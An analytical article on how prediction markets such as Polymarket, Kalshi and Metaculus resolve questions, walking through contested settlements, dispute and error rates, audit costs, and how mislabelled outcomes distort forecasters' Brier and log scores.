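Voters tend to follow earlier resolutions. When Polymarket ran a market on whether Elon Musk would leave DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting initiative, voters treated it as established that he had joined because an earlier market on that question had resolved Yes. Some might have argued that he had never formally joined.

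Voters also consider the "spirit of the market", meaning what a reasonable trader would have understood when it opened. PolymarketGuide gives the example of a market on whether someone ate a sandwich. Most people would assume that a hot dog doesn't count, even if some technical definitions include it. A market on whether Donald Trump will give someone a nickname calls for a broader reading, in which anything that works as a nickname counts. Metaculus' administrators apply similar common sense, but in a token vote the judgment is made by whichever anonymous voters hold the most tokens.

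Many markets also accept "a consensus of credible reporting", which lets them resolve once reliable news outlets agree, without waiting for an official source. Voters apply this rule unevenly. In a market on the 2025 Detroit Grand Prix, they insisted on official confirmation from IndyCar, although the rules accepted a consensus of reporting. A market on New York's Democratic mayoral primary had similar wording and resolved on news reports without a dispute.

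Voters can be very strict when the rules name an official source. According to PolymarketGuide, a market on an executive order resolves No if the order hasn't appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, by noon the next day, even if the president signed it in time. Metaculus would normally assume that such a question was about the signing and look for another source. The same event could therefore produce a Yes on Metaculus and a No on Polymarket, with both sites following their own rules.

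Some of the unwritten rules are hard for an outsider to guess. In a market on whether there would be another commercial airline evacuation before March, a proposer answered No shortly after midnight Eastern Time on March 1. The market had to stay open for another five hours because the US aviation regulator reports incidents in local time, and it was still February 28 in Hawaii.

Polymarket can settle some of these arguments in advance by publishing a clarification. It says that clarifications can't change a question's fundamental intent and that voters should take them into account. Nechepurenko matched clarifications to the oracle requests they affected, and in 83% of the matches the clarification came after the request opened but before anyone proposed an answer. Traders in those cases may have bought shares under the old wording, as on Metaculus. A clarification also gives voters an obvious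 answer to converge on, so Polymarket can strongly influence the result without casting a vote.

### The new system of late 2026

In October 2026 Polymarket began testing a rebuilt set of contracts called Protocol V2. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) reports that V2 can take results from UMA, Chainlink (a price-feed provider) and other sources. Polymarket planned to start using it for all new markets on November 2, while UMA's documentation gave a tentative date of November 11.

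V2 keeps the reset after a first dispute and the token vote after a second, but Risk Labs and Polymarket control more of the steps around them. Proposers must submit answers through a service run by Risk Labs, and the contracts block proposals sent directly to the blockchain. This is meant to stop people from watching for other proposers' pending answers and submitting first to take the reward.

V2 also stores clarifications in UMA's contract. UMA tells proposers and disputers to treat each one as a full replacement for the original rules and any earlier updates. According to OpenZeppelin, the software only records the new text, and voters are responsible for applying it.

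An undisputed answer no longer becomes final automatically when time runs out. OpenZeppelin says a "trusted resolver" must first settle the request. V2 sets no limit on how long a market can remain unresolved. If UMA's process stalls, a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can enter the result directly.

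## What happened in the best-known contested settlements?

Much of the distrust of prediction-market resolutions comes from a handful of disputes in 2025 and 2026. The Polymarket cases all predate Protocol V2, and each went to UMA's token holders. The losing side usually called the result a scam. It had a strong argument in some cases, but in others the result followed a reasonable reading of the rules. Most of the reported sums are trading volumes, which overstate the losses.

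### The Ukraine minerals deal

In March 2025 Polymarket had a market on whether Donald Trump would secure a rare earth minerals agreement with Ukraine by the end of the month. It resolved Yes on March 25, although nobody had confirmed a deal, according to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market*.

The question left a little room for a Yes. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, it was about whether Ukraine would agree to Trump's proposal, and a government can accept terms before the two sides conclude a deal. But Polymarket had clarified that it was too early to resolve the market because there was no mutual agreement, and with six days left, the market clearly should have stayed open.

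Token holders chose Yes anyway. The news outlet Wu Blockchain reported that a single holder had used three wallets to cast 5 million tokens, about 25% of the votes. That holder may well have tipped the result but couldn't have decided it alone, because those figures imply about 20 million votes in total, and a majority needed more than 5 million from other people. Some of those people may have sincerely favored Yes, and others may have expected it to win and wanted to avoid the penalty for voting with the minority.

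About $7 million had changed hands. The company acknowledged that the market had resolved against users' expectations and Polymarket's own clarification. It called the situation unprecedented and promised better monitoring, but refused refunds, saying "this wasn't a market failure". UMA said it was reviewing the case with Polymarket. Galaxy (2026), a crypto investment firm, notes in its commentary on a later dispute that Polymarket did pay refunds in 2024, after a disputed market about Barron Trump and a crypto token called DJT.

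The fault here was mostly in the voting, since voters chose an answer that a clarification had already ruled out. Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* attributes UMA's later restriction on who can propose answers to this episode. UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) gives the aim as reducing premature and low-quality proposals. The restriction might have stopped someone from proposing Yes in March, but it doesn't limit how anyone votes.

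### Zelenskyy's suit

A few months later, UMA's voters had to settle a Polymarket question on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. People disagreed about whether an outfit he had worn counted as a suit.

Traders who had bet on Yes argued that countless articles in reputable outlets had called Zelenskyy's outfit a suit, and that this amounted to a consensus of credible reporting. The other side had a precedent from May, when UMA settled the same question by deciding that a similar outfit he had worn wasn't a suit. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* cites a menswear expert who told Wired that the new outfit met the technical definition of a suit, but that most people wouldn't think of it as one.

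The expert's answer supports both sides. The "spirit of the market" convention, which puts ordinary usage ahead of technical definitions, and the May precedent together make No a defensible answer. But if many news outlets call something a suit, that is also evidence of ordinary usage, which supports Yes.

The market first resolved to Yes on July 1, but after nine days and several disputes it ended as No. Traders had exchanged $242 million by then, about $138 million of it in the last six days, after the deadline for wearing a suit had passed and when the market should already have been settled. Those late traders were betting on how UMA would classify clothes that people had already seen.

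Some losing traders accused large token holders of manipulating the vote. UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur replied that there was no evidence of this and that he disliked "meritless accusations". The Defiant also found no proof, but pointed out that all UMA tokens together were worth only $95 million, far less than the market's trading volume. However, an attacker could have won less than that volume suggests.

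The trouble began because a market worth this much depended on a word that people use loosely. People had already disagreed about this man's clothes in the May market, and Polymarket could have defined the word or named someone to judge. The evidence was clear, but even better voters would have had to choose between two plausible meanings of the word.

### Khamenei's death

Kalshi handles disputes itself, so token holders had no part in the dispute over its market "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?" The contract covered the Iranian leader's departure before March 1, 2026. Under the terms quoted in Next Event Horizon's *The Chaos Of Khamenei Prediction Markets*, if he left solely because he died, Kalshi would pay both sides according to the last traded price before his death. If that price was missing or seemed unfair, a committee would decide on a fair split.

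US and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei on February 28, the last day that counted for the market. Many traders expected $1 for each Yes share because he was out as Supreme Leader, but Kalshi applied the death provision.

The provision changes what the price means. Let *a* be the probability that Khamenei leaves office alive before the deadline and *d* the probability that he dies in office first. A Yes share pays $1 in the first case, the last price *p* in the second, and nothing otherwise. If the price holds steady until the end, its fair value satisfies

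*p* = *a* + *d* × *p*, which gives *p* = *a* / (1 − *d*).

This is the probability that he leaves office, given that he doesn't die. Suppose there was a 2% chance that he would leave office alive and a 30% chance that he would die. Someone who read only the title would value a Yes share at 32 cents, but under the full terms it was worth about 3 cents. If enough people misread the contract to push the last price before his death to 32 cents, Kalshi would pay 32 cents per Yes share and 68 cents per No share, even though the title suggests that No had lost.

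Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, said that the company doesn't list markets directly tied to death and had designed the rules to stop people from profiting from a death. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Kalshi also cited US laws against such markets. Traders were especially angry because Kalshi had promoted the market heavily on social media for days. Michigan Public also describes the refund slightly differently, as based on the last price before Khamenei's death was confirmed, while the terms referred to the death itself. The difference could matter a great deal to people who traded between the strike and the confirmation.

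Mansour also promised to reimburse all fees from the market. On March 2 Kalshi told its regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), that it was amending its general rulebook to explicitly authorize this kind of settlement, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*.

Three days later, two traders filed the *Risch v Kalshi complaint* (2026), a proposed class action in a federal court in California. According to Fox Business' *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets* (2026), they called the contract "clear, unambiguous and binary" and argued that everyone, including Kalshi, knew that an 85-year-old autocrat was most likely to leave office by dying. Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi Sued Over Death Carveout in Iran Leader Prediction Market* (2026) reports that they also accused Kalshi of not adequately disclosing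 the provision until news of the death spread, and of continuing to take bets as reports of strikes came in. Bloomberg Law gives the market's size as $54 million, while DeFi Rate puts the volume before the halt at $21.7 million.

The terms covered Khamenei's death and required paying by the last price, so the settlement is easier to defend than the way Kalshi presented the market. InGame, a gambling-industry news site, observes that a plain reading of the title would make death a Yes. Gil would call this a misaligned question, like the North Korean missile contract. The fault was the gap between the title and the terms, since there was no doubt that Khamenei had left office.

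### Strategy's bitcoin sale

Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, is known for buying and holding bitcoin. Polymarket ran a series of markets on whether it would sell any by certain dates. CryptoSlate's *MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by May 31, 2026?* reproduces the rule from another market in the series, which resolves Yes if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin" by 11:59 PM Eastern Time on the stated date. The main sources for resolving the market were information from the company and blockchain data, with a consensus of credible reporting as a backup.

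On June 1, 2026, Strategy disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between May 26 and May 31. The sale was tiny for a company with more than 843,000 bitcoin, but the rule covered "any" sale. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026) quotes the company's executive chairman, Michael Saylor, as saying on an earlier earnings call that the company would probably sell some bitcoin to pay a dividend.

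After the filing, Yes shares in the May 31 market rose from about 10 cents to about 80. At 1 PM Eastern Time, Polymarket added a note to the market page saying that nothing had confirmed a sale within the market's time frame and that later confirmation "does not qualify". Yes shares fell below one cent within seconds.

Yes traders argued that the sale had to happen by May 31 and that the company's own filing proved it had. No traders argued that no public information supported a Yes resolution by the deadline. Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) reports that some token holders defended No on Discord by pointing out that the announcement came too late.

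Yes fits the original text better, because the rule set a deadline for selling but not for announcing the sale, and companies and statistical agencies routinely report on a period after it ends. The best argument for No is the practical one that if later evidence always counts, nobody knows how long to wait before resolving a market No, since a company could reveal an old sale months afterwards. A cutoff date for evidence would have solved this, but Polymarket didn't supply one until after the filing.

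Galaxy, which disclosed that it held Yes shares, called the note a retroactive rule change. It also wrote that everyone who bought Yes had predicted the future correctly. That is true of people who paid 10 cents in May, but not of those who bought after the filing. One trader, who regarded the shares as free money, bought about 700,000 of them at around 76 cents. The sale was already public, so the trader was betting roughly $530,000 on how Polymarket and UMA would apply the rules.

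No was proposed and disputed twice, and the market went to a token vote. No won with 98.6% of the voting power, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). Before the vote ended, a trader called willo2 had argued that voters would have to approve No even if they found it ridiculous, because Polymarket had written the answer into the rules. Galaxy similarly describes Polymarket's clarifications as formally advisory but binding in practice, and says that voters have never overturned one. The minerals vote is a counterexample, but the Strategy vote fits the description. Once Polymarket had posted its clarification, any voter who wanted to be in the majority knew what to choose. The 98.6% is therefore weak evidence of how many voters thought No was the better reading of the original rule.

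The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) puts the trading volume at more than $60 million, while Galaxy puts it at $301 million. The markets for June 30 and December 31 resolved Yes without a dispute. Someone using the series of resolutions as data would conclude that Strategy first sold in June, although the company's own filing dates the sale to May.

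Polymarket's note is its public justification for the result. Two traders, William Wood and Thomas Bush, have since sued the company in a New York state court. According to ReadWrite's *Polymarket lawsuit challenges Bitcoin market resolution rules*, their complaint says Polymarket can't attribute the outcome to UMA, because Polymarket drafted the rules, posted the note, kept trading open afterwards and accepted the result. They want $1 for each Yes share, plus further damages.

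The dispute started with a gap in the wording of the criteria, and Polymarket made it much worse by filling the gap after the answer was known. The evidence of the sale was excellent. The No resolution is probably wrong under the original criteria but correct under the amended ones.

### A "permanent" peace with Iran

Two weeks later, UMA's voters got another large case, a market on whether the US and Iran would reach a "permanent peace deal" by June 15, 2026. Manifold's *US x Iran permanent peace deal by June 30?*, a play-money copy of a related market with a later deadline, reproduces the rule. The agreement had to say explicitly that military hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, or use equivalent language. Explicitly temporary agreements didn't count.

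Just before the deadline, both governments confirmed a memorandum of understanding. Supporters of Yes relied on those confirmations and on the Trump administration's claim that the memorandum had ended the conflict. Supporters of No pointed out that it included a 60-day ceasefire and left Iran's nuclear program and the sanctions for later talks. On June 17 Trump told reporters that if he didn't like it, the US would go back to shooting, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). Voting was still open, and more than 99% of the voting power cast by then was for Yes.

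The 60-day ceasefire is a stronger argument for No than Trump's remark, because the rule excluded temporary agreements. A voter would have had to decide whether the ceasefire was the whole deal or only its first stage. Trump's remark is a weaker objection because the rule was about what the agreement indicated, and a president can threaten to break a permanent treaty too.

The June 15 market had attracted more than $120 million in trading. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026) reports that the often-quoted figure of $345 million covers trading on whether and when the two countries would make peace. This dispute came from both the wording and the evidence. Despite a careful attempt in the rule to define "permanent", the negotiators produced a document that both sides of the dispute could quote.

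### Voters who bet on the cases they judge

In several of these disputes, the losers suspected that the voters had bet on the other side. The Wall Street Journal tested this in its May 2026 analysis, which Mint carried. It used a year of Polymarket and blockchain data to look for links between wallets that voted in UMA disputes and accounts that traded on Polymarket. It could directly link at least 60% of active voters to a Polymarket account. A voter had a financial stake in nearly one in five disputes, or more than 300.

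These numbers show that conflicts of interest are common, and UMA's rules permit them. But having a Polymarket account isn't itself a conflict, since the owner may never have traded in the disputed market. The one-in-five figure does measure conflicts, and the true share could be higher because voters can trade through accounts that nobody has linked to them. But it includes disputes where the voter with a stake cast very few tokens or voted against their own shares.

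The ten largest wallets usually cast most of the votes, but wallets don't correspond one-to-one with people. One person can use several wallets, as the holder in the minerals vote reportedly did, and one voting operation can represent many people. UMA.rocks, a startup that votes with tokens pooled from many holders, cast 8% of the votes in recent disputes. A separate Bloomberg analysis of votes concluded that nine anonymous wallets had effectively gained control of the most contested outcomes.

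The Journal did not show that conflicts of interest led to wrong outcomes. That would require evidence that removing the conflicted votes changes a result and that the other answer fits the rules better, and it reported neither. Its main example was a market on whether Israel and Hezbollah would reach a ceasefire. Israel agreed to a truce with the Lebanese government, and traders disagreed about whether this counted as a deal with Hezbollah. Garrick Wilhelm, a newcomer who had bet $567 on No, thought the rules clearly supported him, but 87% of the tokens in the vote went to Yes.

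If UMA.rocks cast 8% of the votes in that dispute, all for Yes, then without them Yes would still have had 79 of the remaining 92 percentage points, or 86%. UMA.rocks could still have had influence, because some traders treat it as a sign of how everyone else will vote. A large majority also doesn't prove that the answer was correct, since UMA penalizes voters who disagree with the majority. Counting conflicts of interest can't settle whether a truce with Lebanon binds Hezbollah, because that is a question about the wording.

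UMA and Polymarket defended the system. James Fry, a spokesman for Risk Labs, said the foundation had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a small number of traders who had lost money. Polymarket said UMA spreads authority across a transparent framework rather than giving it to a single decision maker. Its founder, Shayne Coplan, had conceded in March that the process was "messy" and said improvements were coming.

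Polymarket's own staff resolved disputes until early 2022, when the company settled with the CFTC over alleged violations of US rules. It then handed disputes to token holders, which supported its argument that it was an offshore platform outside US regulation. Nic Carter, an investor in crypto companies, told the Journal that Polymarket should take responsibility for resolving disputes itself.

A trader known as Scout sat on UMA.rocks' voting committee until April 2026, when it fired him over allegations of past market manipulation, which he denied. He admitted that he routinely bet on disputes while voting on them. He defended the practice by arguing that voters with no money at stake spend "five minutes max" on research, while those with a stake have a reason to get the answer right. But a stake rewards voters for the answer that pays them, whether or not it is right. A voter who studies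 a case and then buys shares may be well informed, but one who bought a month earlier has a reason to defend that position whatever the evidence shows.

A voter who trades can also hurt other traders without changing any verdict. Someone who knows how a large block of tokens will vote can buy the winning side before the result is public, from sellers who can judge only by the rules. The crypto news site DL News found that prominent members of one trading group on Discord had won thousands of dollars on disputed markets and rarely lost. One of them, known as Kylasa, was among the ten biggest winners in seven recent disputes. Kylasa denied wrongdoing and said members often disagreed about outcomes. People who read rules unusually well could have built the same record honestly.

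## How often are resolutions annulled, disputed or wrong?

Published rates of annulled or disputed resolutions range from about 0.2% to 8%, but they measure different things, since some count cancelled questions and others count formal challenges. The best evidence on errors comes from a small study in which a person checked resolutions against the criteria and the facts.

### An audit of 100 questions

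Bosse and colleagues, of the forecasting company FutureSearch, ran that study. In autumn 2025 their language-model agents drafted 14,073 questions, of which 1,499 remained after automated filtering. These were inspired mostly by news articles and asked about events due between mid-October and the end of December. In January 2026 other agents resolved 436 of them as Yes (29.1%) and 1,058 as No (70.6%), and annulled five (0.3%).

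An expert forecaster then resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand and found four errors. The agents had resolved one question Yes instead of No and another No instead of Yes. They had also answered two of the three questions that the expert judged should have been annulled. One of those three failed because of the US government shutdown, and the other two relied on sources that didn't publish the required data.

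From these counts, the paper estimates an annulment rate of 3.9% and an error rate of 4.9%. These are higher than the raw 3% and 4% because the calculation starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. With *k* cases in a sample of *n*, the estimate is (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2), which gives 4/102 and 5/102.

The uncertainty matters more than that adjustment. The 95% interval is 1.1% to 8.4% for annulments and 1.6% to 9.8% for errors, so the resolver might be wrong about anywhere from one question in 60 to one in 10. If only the two reversed answers count as errors, the same method gives an estimate of 2.9% and an interval of roughly 0.6% to 7%. The expert's answers are also one person's judgment and can be mistaken.

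If three in 100 questions needed annulling, about 45 of the 1,499 did, but the agents annulled only five. Their low annulment rate is due more to failing to annul questions that needed it than to the quality of the questions.

### Is that better than Metaculus?

Bosse and colleagues compare their annulment rate of about 4% with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus, and conclude that their automated system's questions are at least as good as human-written ones. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because 8% lies inside the interval around their 4% estimate, and they don't say how many Metaculus questions the 8% is based on or which years it covers.

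The two rates also measure different things, since the 4% is an estimate of how many questions an expert would annul, while the 8% is how many a platform did annul. The FutureSearch figure for actual annulments is 0.3%, but that does not show that its questions were 25 times better than the platform's.

The mix of questions may differ too. The 8% may include conditional questions that weren't faulty but whose condition wasn't met. Some Metaculus questions also stay open for years, which gives their assumptions more time to fail, while the FutureSearch questions all had to resolve within about three months.

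FutureSearch also had expert forecasters rate 149 of its questions, and they rejected 12 (8.1%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. These ratings need some caution because the printed counts add up to 159, though the 122 given for accepted questions is probably a misprint for 112, which fits both the total and the stated 75.2%. A rejection rate above the annulment rate would make sense, because a gap in the wording matters only if something happens that the wording doesn't cover. But with samples this small, the difference could be chance.

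Some research projects report a much larger number, but it is the share of questions they discarded, not the share that were wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes a pipeline that generated 4,763 questions and discarded 2,095 of them, or 44%. It dropped a question if a web-searching model couldn't resolve it, or if that model's answer differed from the one derived from the original news article. The checking model was probably wrong about some of the discarded questions, and others may have been faulty.

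### Counting disputes on Polymarket

Researchers can count Polymarket's disputes because the blockchain records them publicly, but published dispute rates differ by a factor of about seven.

Nechepurenko found 1,604 disputes for 159,447 proposals up to the end of November 2025, a rate of 1.0%. The disputes cover roughly 1,350 different questions, because 253 of them were against a new proposal on a question that had already been reset.

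Wen and colleagues found a rate of 0.4% at almost the same time. They downloaded 140,582 market records from Polymarket's public data service in late October 2025, and 558 were marked as disputed. Their denominator includes markets that were still open, many of which had no proposed answer to dispute yet. Their count of disputes is probably also too low. Mahrous (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, found that about a third of the resolved markets from the same service have no record of their dispute history. Most of these are older markets, and any disputes they had don't appear in the data.

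Mahrous counted 1,634 disputed markets (0.31%) among the 529,408 with a record that were created between January 2023 and May 2026. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has the largest count. Its blockchain records, which run up to September 1, 2026, show 4,334 disputes and 2,123,464 proposals, a rate of 0.2%.

| Source | Data up to | Disputes | Counted against | Rate |
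|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | October 2025 | 558 | 140,582 market records, open or closed | 0.40% |
| Nechepurenko | November 2025 | 1,604 | 159,447 proposals | 1.01% |
| Mahrous | May 2026 | 1,634 | 529,408 resolved markets with a dispute record | 0.31% |
| Jia and colleagues | August 2026 | 4,334 | 2,123,464 proposals | 0.20% |

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives a dispute rate of about 1.5% for proposals on UMA. That is close to Nechepurenko's rate for Polymarket's earlier years, but far too high for 2026.

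News reports usually give the number of disputes without a denominator, which makes the trend look alarming. The Defiant reported in early June 2026 that more than 1,150 Polymarket markets had already been disputed that year, more than in all of 2025. Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion Dollar Polymarket Disputes*, citing Bloomberg, puts the number at 230 in April, up from 79 six months earlier.

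But the share of proposals that were disputed fell, from 1% to roughly 0.14%. Subtracting Nechepurenko's totals from those of Jia and colleagues leaves about 2,730 disputes and 1.96 million proposals for the nine months from December 2025 to August 2026, or about 300 disputes a month. The 0.14% figure is rough because the two datasets may not cover exactly the same contracts, but that would not easily explain such a large fall.

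Two changes probably contributed. Polymarket began listing large numbers of short, repetitive markets, and almost three-quarters of the markets Mahrous studied date from 2026. In August 2025, UMA also approved its restriction on who can propose answers. In Nechepurenko's data, people disputed 2.6% of first proposals under an older version of Polymarket's contracts and 0.26% under a newer version, whose earliest proposals date from that August. But the newer version also handled a different mix of markets, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the restriction helped.

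There is no comparable rate for Kalshi. *Two Models of Event Finality* (2026) reconstructed the histories of 152,694 Kalshi markets from public data but could establish an exact end point for fewer than half of them. Gaps in the records also make it impossible to tell how often Kalshi changed a result before making it final.

### Which markets draw disputes

Sports markets accounted for 31.5% of the disputes that Wen and colleagues classified, politics for 20.4% and crypto for 16.7%. These shares don't make sports especially contentious, because Polymarket lists a great many sports markets. The risk for a single market depends heavily on the kind of source that settles it, as Mahrous' figures show:

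| What settles the market | Markets | Dispute rate |
|---|---|---|
| A price feed on the blockchain | 3,907 | 0.08% |
| An official sports source | 212,163 | 0.15% |
| A financial data feed | 13,128 | 0.26% |
| The market's description alone | 126,708 | 0.66% |
| No identifiable source | 12,746 | 1.01% |
| An entertainment-industry source, such as a box-office tracker | 475 | 3.79% |

The rates in the first and last rows are uncertain because they are based on only three and 18 disputes. As one would expect, disputes are generally more common where someone has to interpret events than where a source publishes a number or a score. Markets on whether a public figure or news outlet will mention a certain word had a dispute rate of 1.64%.

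Questions with numerical outcomes can still be disputed, however. Markets on whether a cryptocurrency would rise or fall within 15 minutes had a dispute rate of 0.40%, above the average for all markets. The direction of a price leaves little room for interpretation, so some of these disputes may have been about proposals that came too early.

Disputes are also more common in heavily traded markets. Among markets with data on disputes, 0.31% were disputed, but these accounted for 8.6% of the trading volume. The average disputed market therefore had about 28 times the trading volume of the average market.

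One reason is that more people have money at stake in a large market. Half of the markets Mahrous studied had less than $3,542 in total trading. Someone who notices a mistake in one of these may own too few shares to justify posting a bond. In a market worth millions, even a doubtful challenge can be worth the bond.

A dispute also increases a market's volume, because it gives people something new to bet on, as it did in the market on Zelenskyy's suit. Of the 2,358 disputed markets that Jia and colleagues examined, all but 11 had trades within 24 hours of the first dispute. The factor of 28 therefore overstates the risk of dispute for a market that is already large.

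### Why a dispute rate is not an error rate

Many disputes fail, including both challenges to the "No" answer on Strategy's bitcoin sale. In Nechepurenko's data, there were 144 disputes under the newest contract version by the end of November 2025. The monthly figures imply that the final value differed from the first proposal in 86 settled cases. All 86 must have been disputed, because an undisputed proposal becomes final unchanged. So roughly 60% of the disputes changed the answer, and the rest failed or were still awaiting a decision.

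Even the number of successful disputes doesn't measure how many resolutions were wrong. If someone proposes Yes too early and a challenger gets the proposal rejected, the dispute corrects the mistake before it becomes the resolution. After a dispute, the resolution is wrong only if the voters choose the wrong answer or uphold a proposal they should have rejected.

Research papers can obscure the difference between disputed and wrong resolutions. Jia and colleagues call their 2,358 disputed markets "wrong-case" markets, although their definition requires only that somebody disputed a proposed resolution. Removing those markets from a dataset as errors would also remove correct resolutions that had survived a challenge.

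Some wrong resolutions are never disputed. If one in every thousand undisputed proposals were wrong, there would have been about 2,100 such errors over the period that Jia and colleagues cover, nearly half the number of disputes. Nobody knows whether the real error rate is higher or lower.

Nechepurenko also reports that from September to November 2025, first proposals under the newest contract version matched the final value in 99.8% to 99.9% of settled cases. Nearly all of them matched because nobody disputed them. A wrong proposal that went unnoticed would count as a match too, so the figure shows only how rarely challengers overturned a proposal. Nechepurenko likewise cautions against reading it as a measure of accuracy.

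Annulment rates have the opposite problem, because they count the failures that a platform noticed and removed. An annulled Metaculus question can't distort anyone's score with a wrong label. The remaining errors are in the questions Metaculus did score, and an annulment rate of 8% doesn't measure them. A careful platform might annul more questions than a careless one and have fewer wrong labels. For example, two of the FutureSearch agents' four known errors were answers to questions they should have annulled.

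Polymarket's nearest equivalent to annulment is a market that ends as 50-50, void or some other unusual result. Mahrous found that this happened in 3,491 of 802,863 resolved markets (0.4%). Many of these results could be correct, for example when the rules prescribe 50-50 for a cancelled game. Others could be mistakes, where the voters should have chosen Yes or No.

### What it would cost to find out

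Measuring the error rate requires a random sample of resolutions, including the undisputed ones, and someone to resolve each question again. If the true error rate is *p* and the auditor wants to estimate it to within a margin of *m* either way, with 95% confidence, the sample needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

questions. For an error rate of 1% and a margin of half a percentage point, that is about 1,520. The FutureSearch expert needed 13 minutes per question on average, even with help from AI, and the hardest took up to 55 minutes. At the average pace the audit would take about 330 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work. At $100 an hour it would cost about $33,000. The contracts that went through Polymarket's dispute process in April 2026 had more than $1 billion in trading volume.

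A smaller audit takes less work but can easily mislead. If 1% of resolutions are wrong, a sample of 100 will contain no errors 37% of the time. Finding no errors in 100 questions rules out only error rates above about 3%. Estimating the FutureSearch error rate to within one percentage point would take nearly 1,500 checks if the true rate is 4%, and the project produced only slightly more questions than that.

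Comparing two platforms is even harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1% and 2%, an auditor would need to check about 2,300 questions from each. That would take roughly 1,000 hours in total, assuming the questions are equally hard to check.

The auditor's own mistakes also matter when errors are this rare. If the original resolver and the auditor each get 1% of answers wrong, on different questions, about half of their disagreements will be the auditor's errors. A second person can catch most of the auditor's mistakes by reviewing only the disagreements. A sample of 1,520 questions would produce about 30 disagreements, which would take less than seven hours to review at the average pace. This check still misses any question that the resolver and the auditor got wrong in the same way.

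An auditor could save some time by checking risky markets more often and weighting the results to match the whole platform. Mahrous built a model that ranks markets by dispute risk from information available at launch, and the riskiest 5% contained 27% of the disputes. But the model was trained on disputes, so it may rank a market as safe because few people would bother to challenge a mistake there. The sample would still need plenty of small, quiet markets, where wrong answers are most likely to go unnoticed.

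## What do wrong and missing resolutions do to a forecaster's score?

The harm a resolver's mistakes do depends on how extreme the forecasts are as well as on the error rate. If 2% of labels are wrong, scores for forecasts near 50% barely change, but an accurate forecast of 1% can score worse than a less accurate one of 3%. Annulments can also make a good forecaster look badly biased if most of the annulled questions would have resolved the same way.

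### How errors change the chance of a Yes label

Take an event with probability *p*. Let *r*₀ be the rate at which the resolver records a true No as Yes, and *r*₁ the rate at which it records a true Yes as No. A Yes label can arise in two ways. Either the event happens and the resolver gets it right, or the event doesn't happen and the resolver gets it wrong. The probability of a Yes label is therefore

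*q* = *p*(1 − *r*₁) + (1 − *p*)*r*₀ = *r*₀ + (1 − *r*₀ − *r*₁)*p*.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) derives the same formula for machine learning, where training examples are often mislabeled. If the two error rates add up to 100%, *q* equals *r*₀ whatever the event's probability, so the labels contain no information about the event.

A proper score rewards a forecaster for reporting *q* instead of *p*. In the earlier example of a resolver who misses a third of obscure events, *r*₀ is zero and *r*₁ is one third, so the formula turns 30% into 20%. The table below assumes errors of 2% in each direction, which is near the low end of the range consistent with the FutureSearch audit.

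| True probability | Probability of a Yes label | Share of Yes labels that are wrong | Variance of the label, compared with error-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 95% | 20.5 times |
| 1% | 3.0% | 67% | 2.9 times |
| 10% | 11.6% | 16% | 1.14 times |
| 30% | 30.8% | 4.5% | 1.015 times |
| 50% | 50% | 2% | the same |
| 99% | 97.0% | 0.02% | 2.9 times |

When resolution errors are equally common in both directions, they pull the probability of a Yes resolution towards 50%. If 2% of resolutions are wrong, events with a 1% chance produce about two false Yeses for each real one, because there are far more non-events than events to get wrong. This makes a perfectly calibrated forecaster look overconfident, since events forecast at 1% appear to happen about 3% of the time and events forecast at 99% only about 97% of the time.

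### When the less accurate forecast wins

With these labels, a forecast of *f* has an expected Brier score of (*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), so the better of two forecasts is the one closer to *q*. This is usually also the one closer to *p*. The errors reverse the order only if the midpoint between the two forecasts lies between *p* and *q*. For an event with a 30% chance, the midpoint must fall between 30% and 30.8%, so few pairs of forecasts are reversed. For a 1% event, the range is 1% to 3%, which covers many disagreements about unlikely events.

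In the extreme case, none of the events happen, but 2% of them are wrongly labeled Yes. A forecast of 1% is then closer to the truth than a forecast of 3%, but both get the same expected Brier score because each is one percentage point away from 2%. The next table also gives the logarithmic penalty, which is the natural-log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better in every column.

| Forecast | Brier, correct labels | Brier, 2% wrong | Log penalty, correct labels | Log penalty, 2% wrong |
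|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0000 | 0.0200 | 0.001 | 0.139 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0197 | 0.010 | 0.102 |
| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.0196 | 0.020 | 0.098 |
| 3% | 0.0009 | 0.0197 | 0.030 | 0.100 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.0205 | 0.051 | 0.110 |

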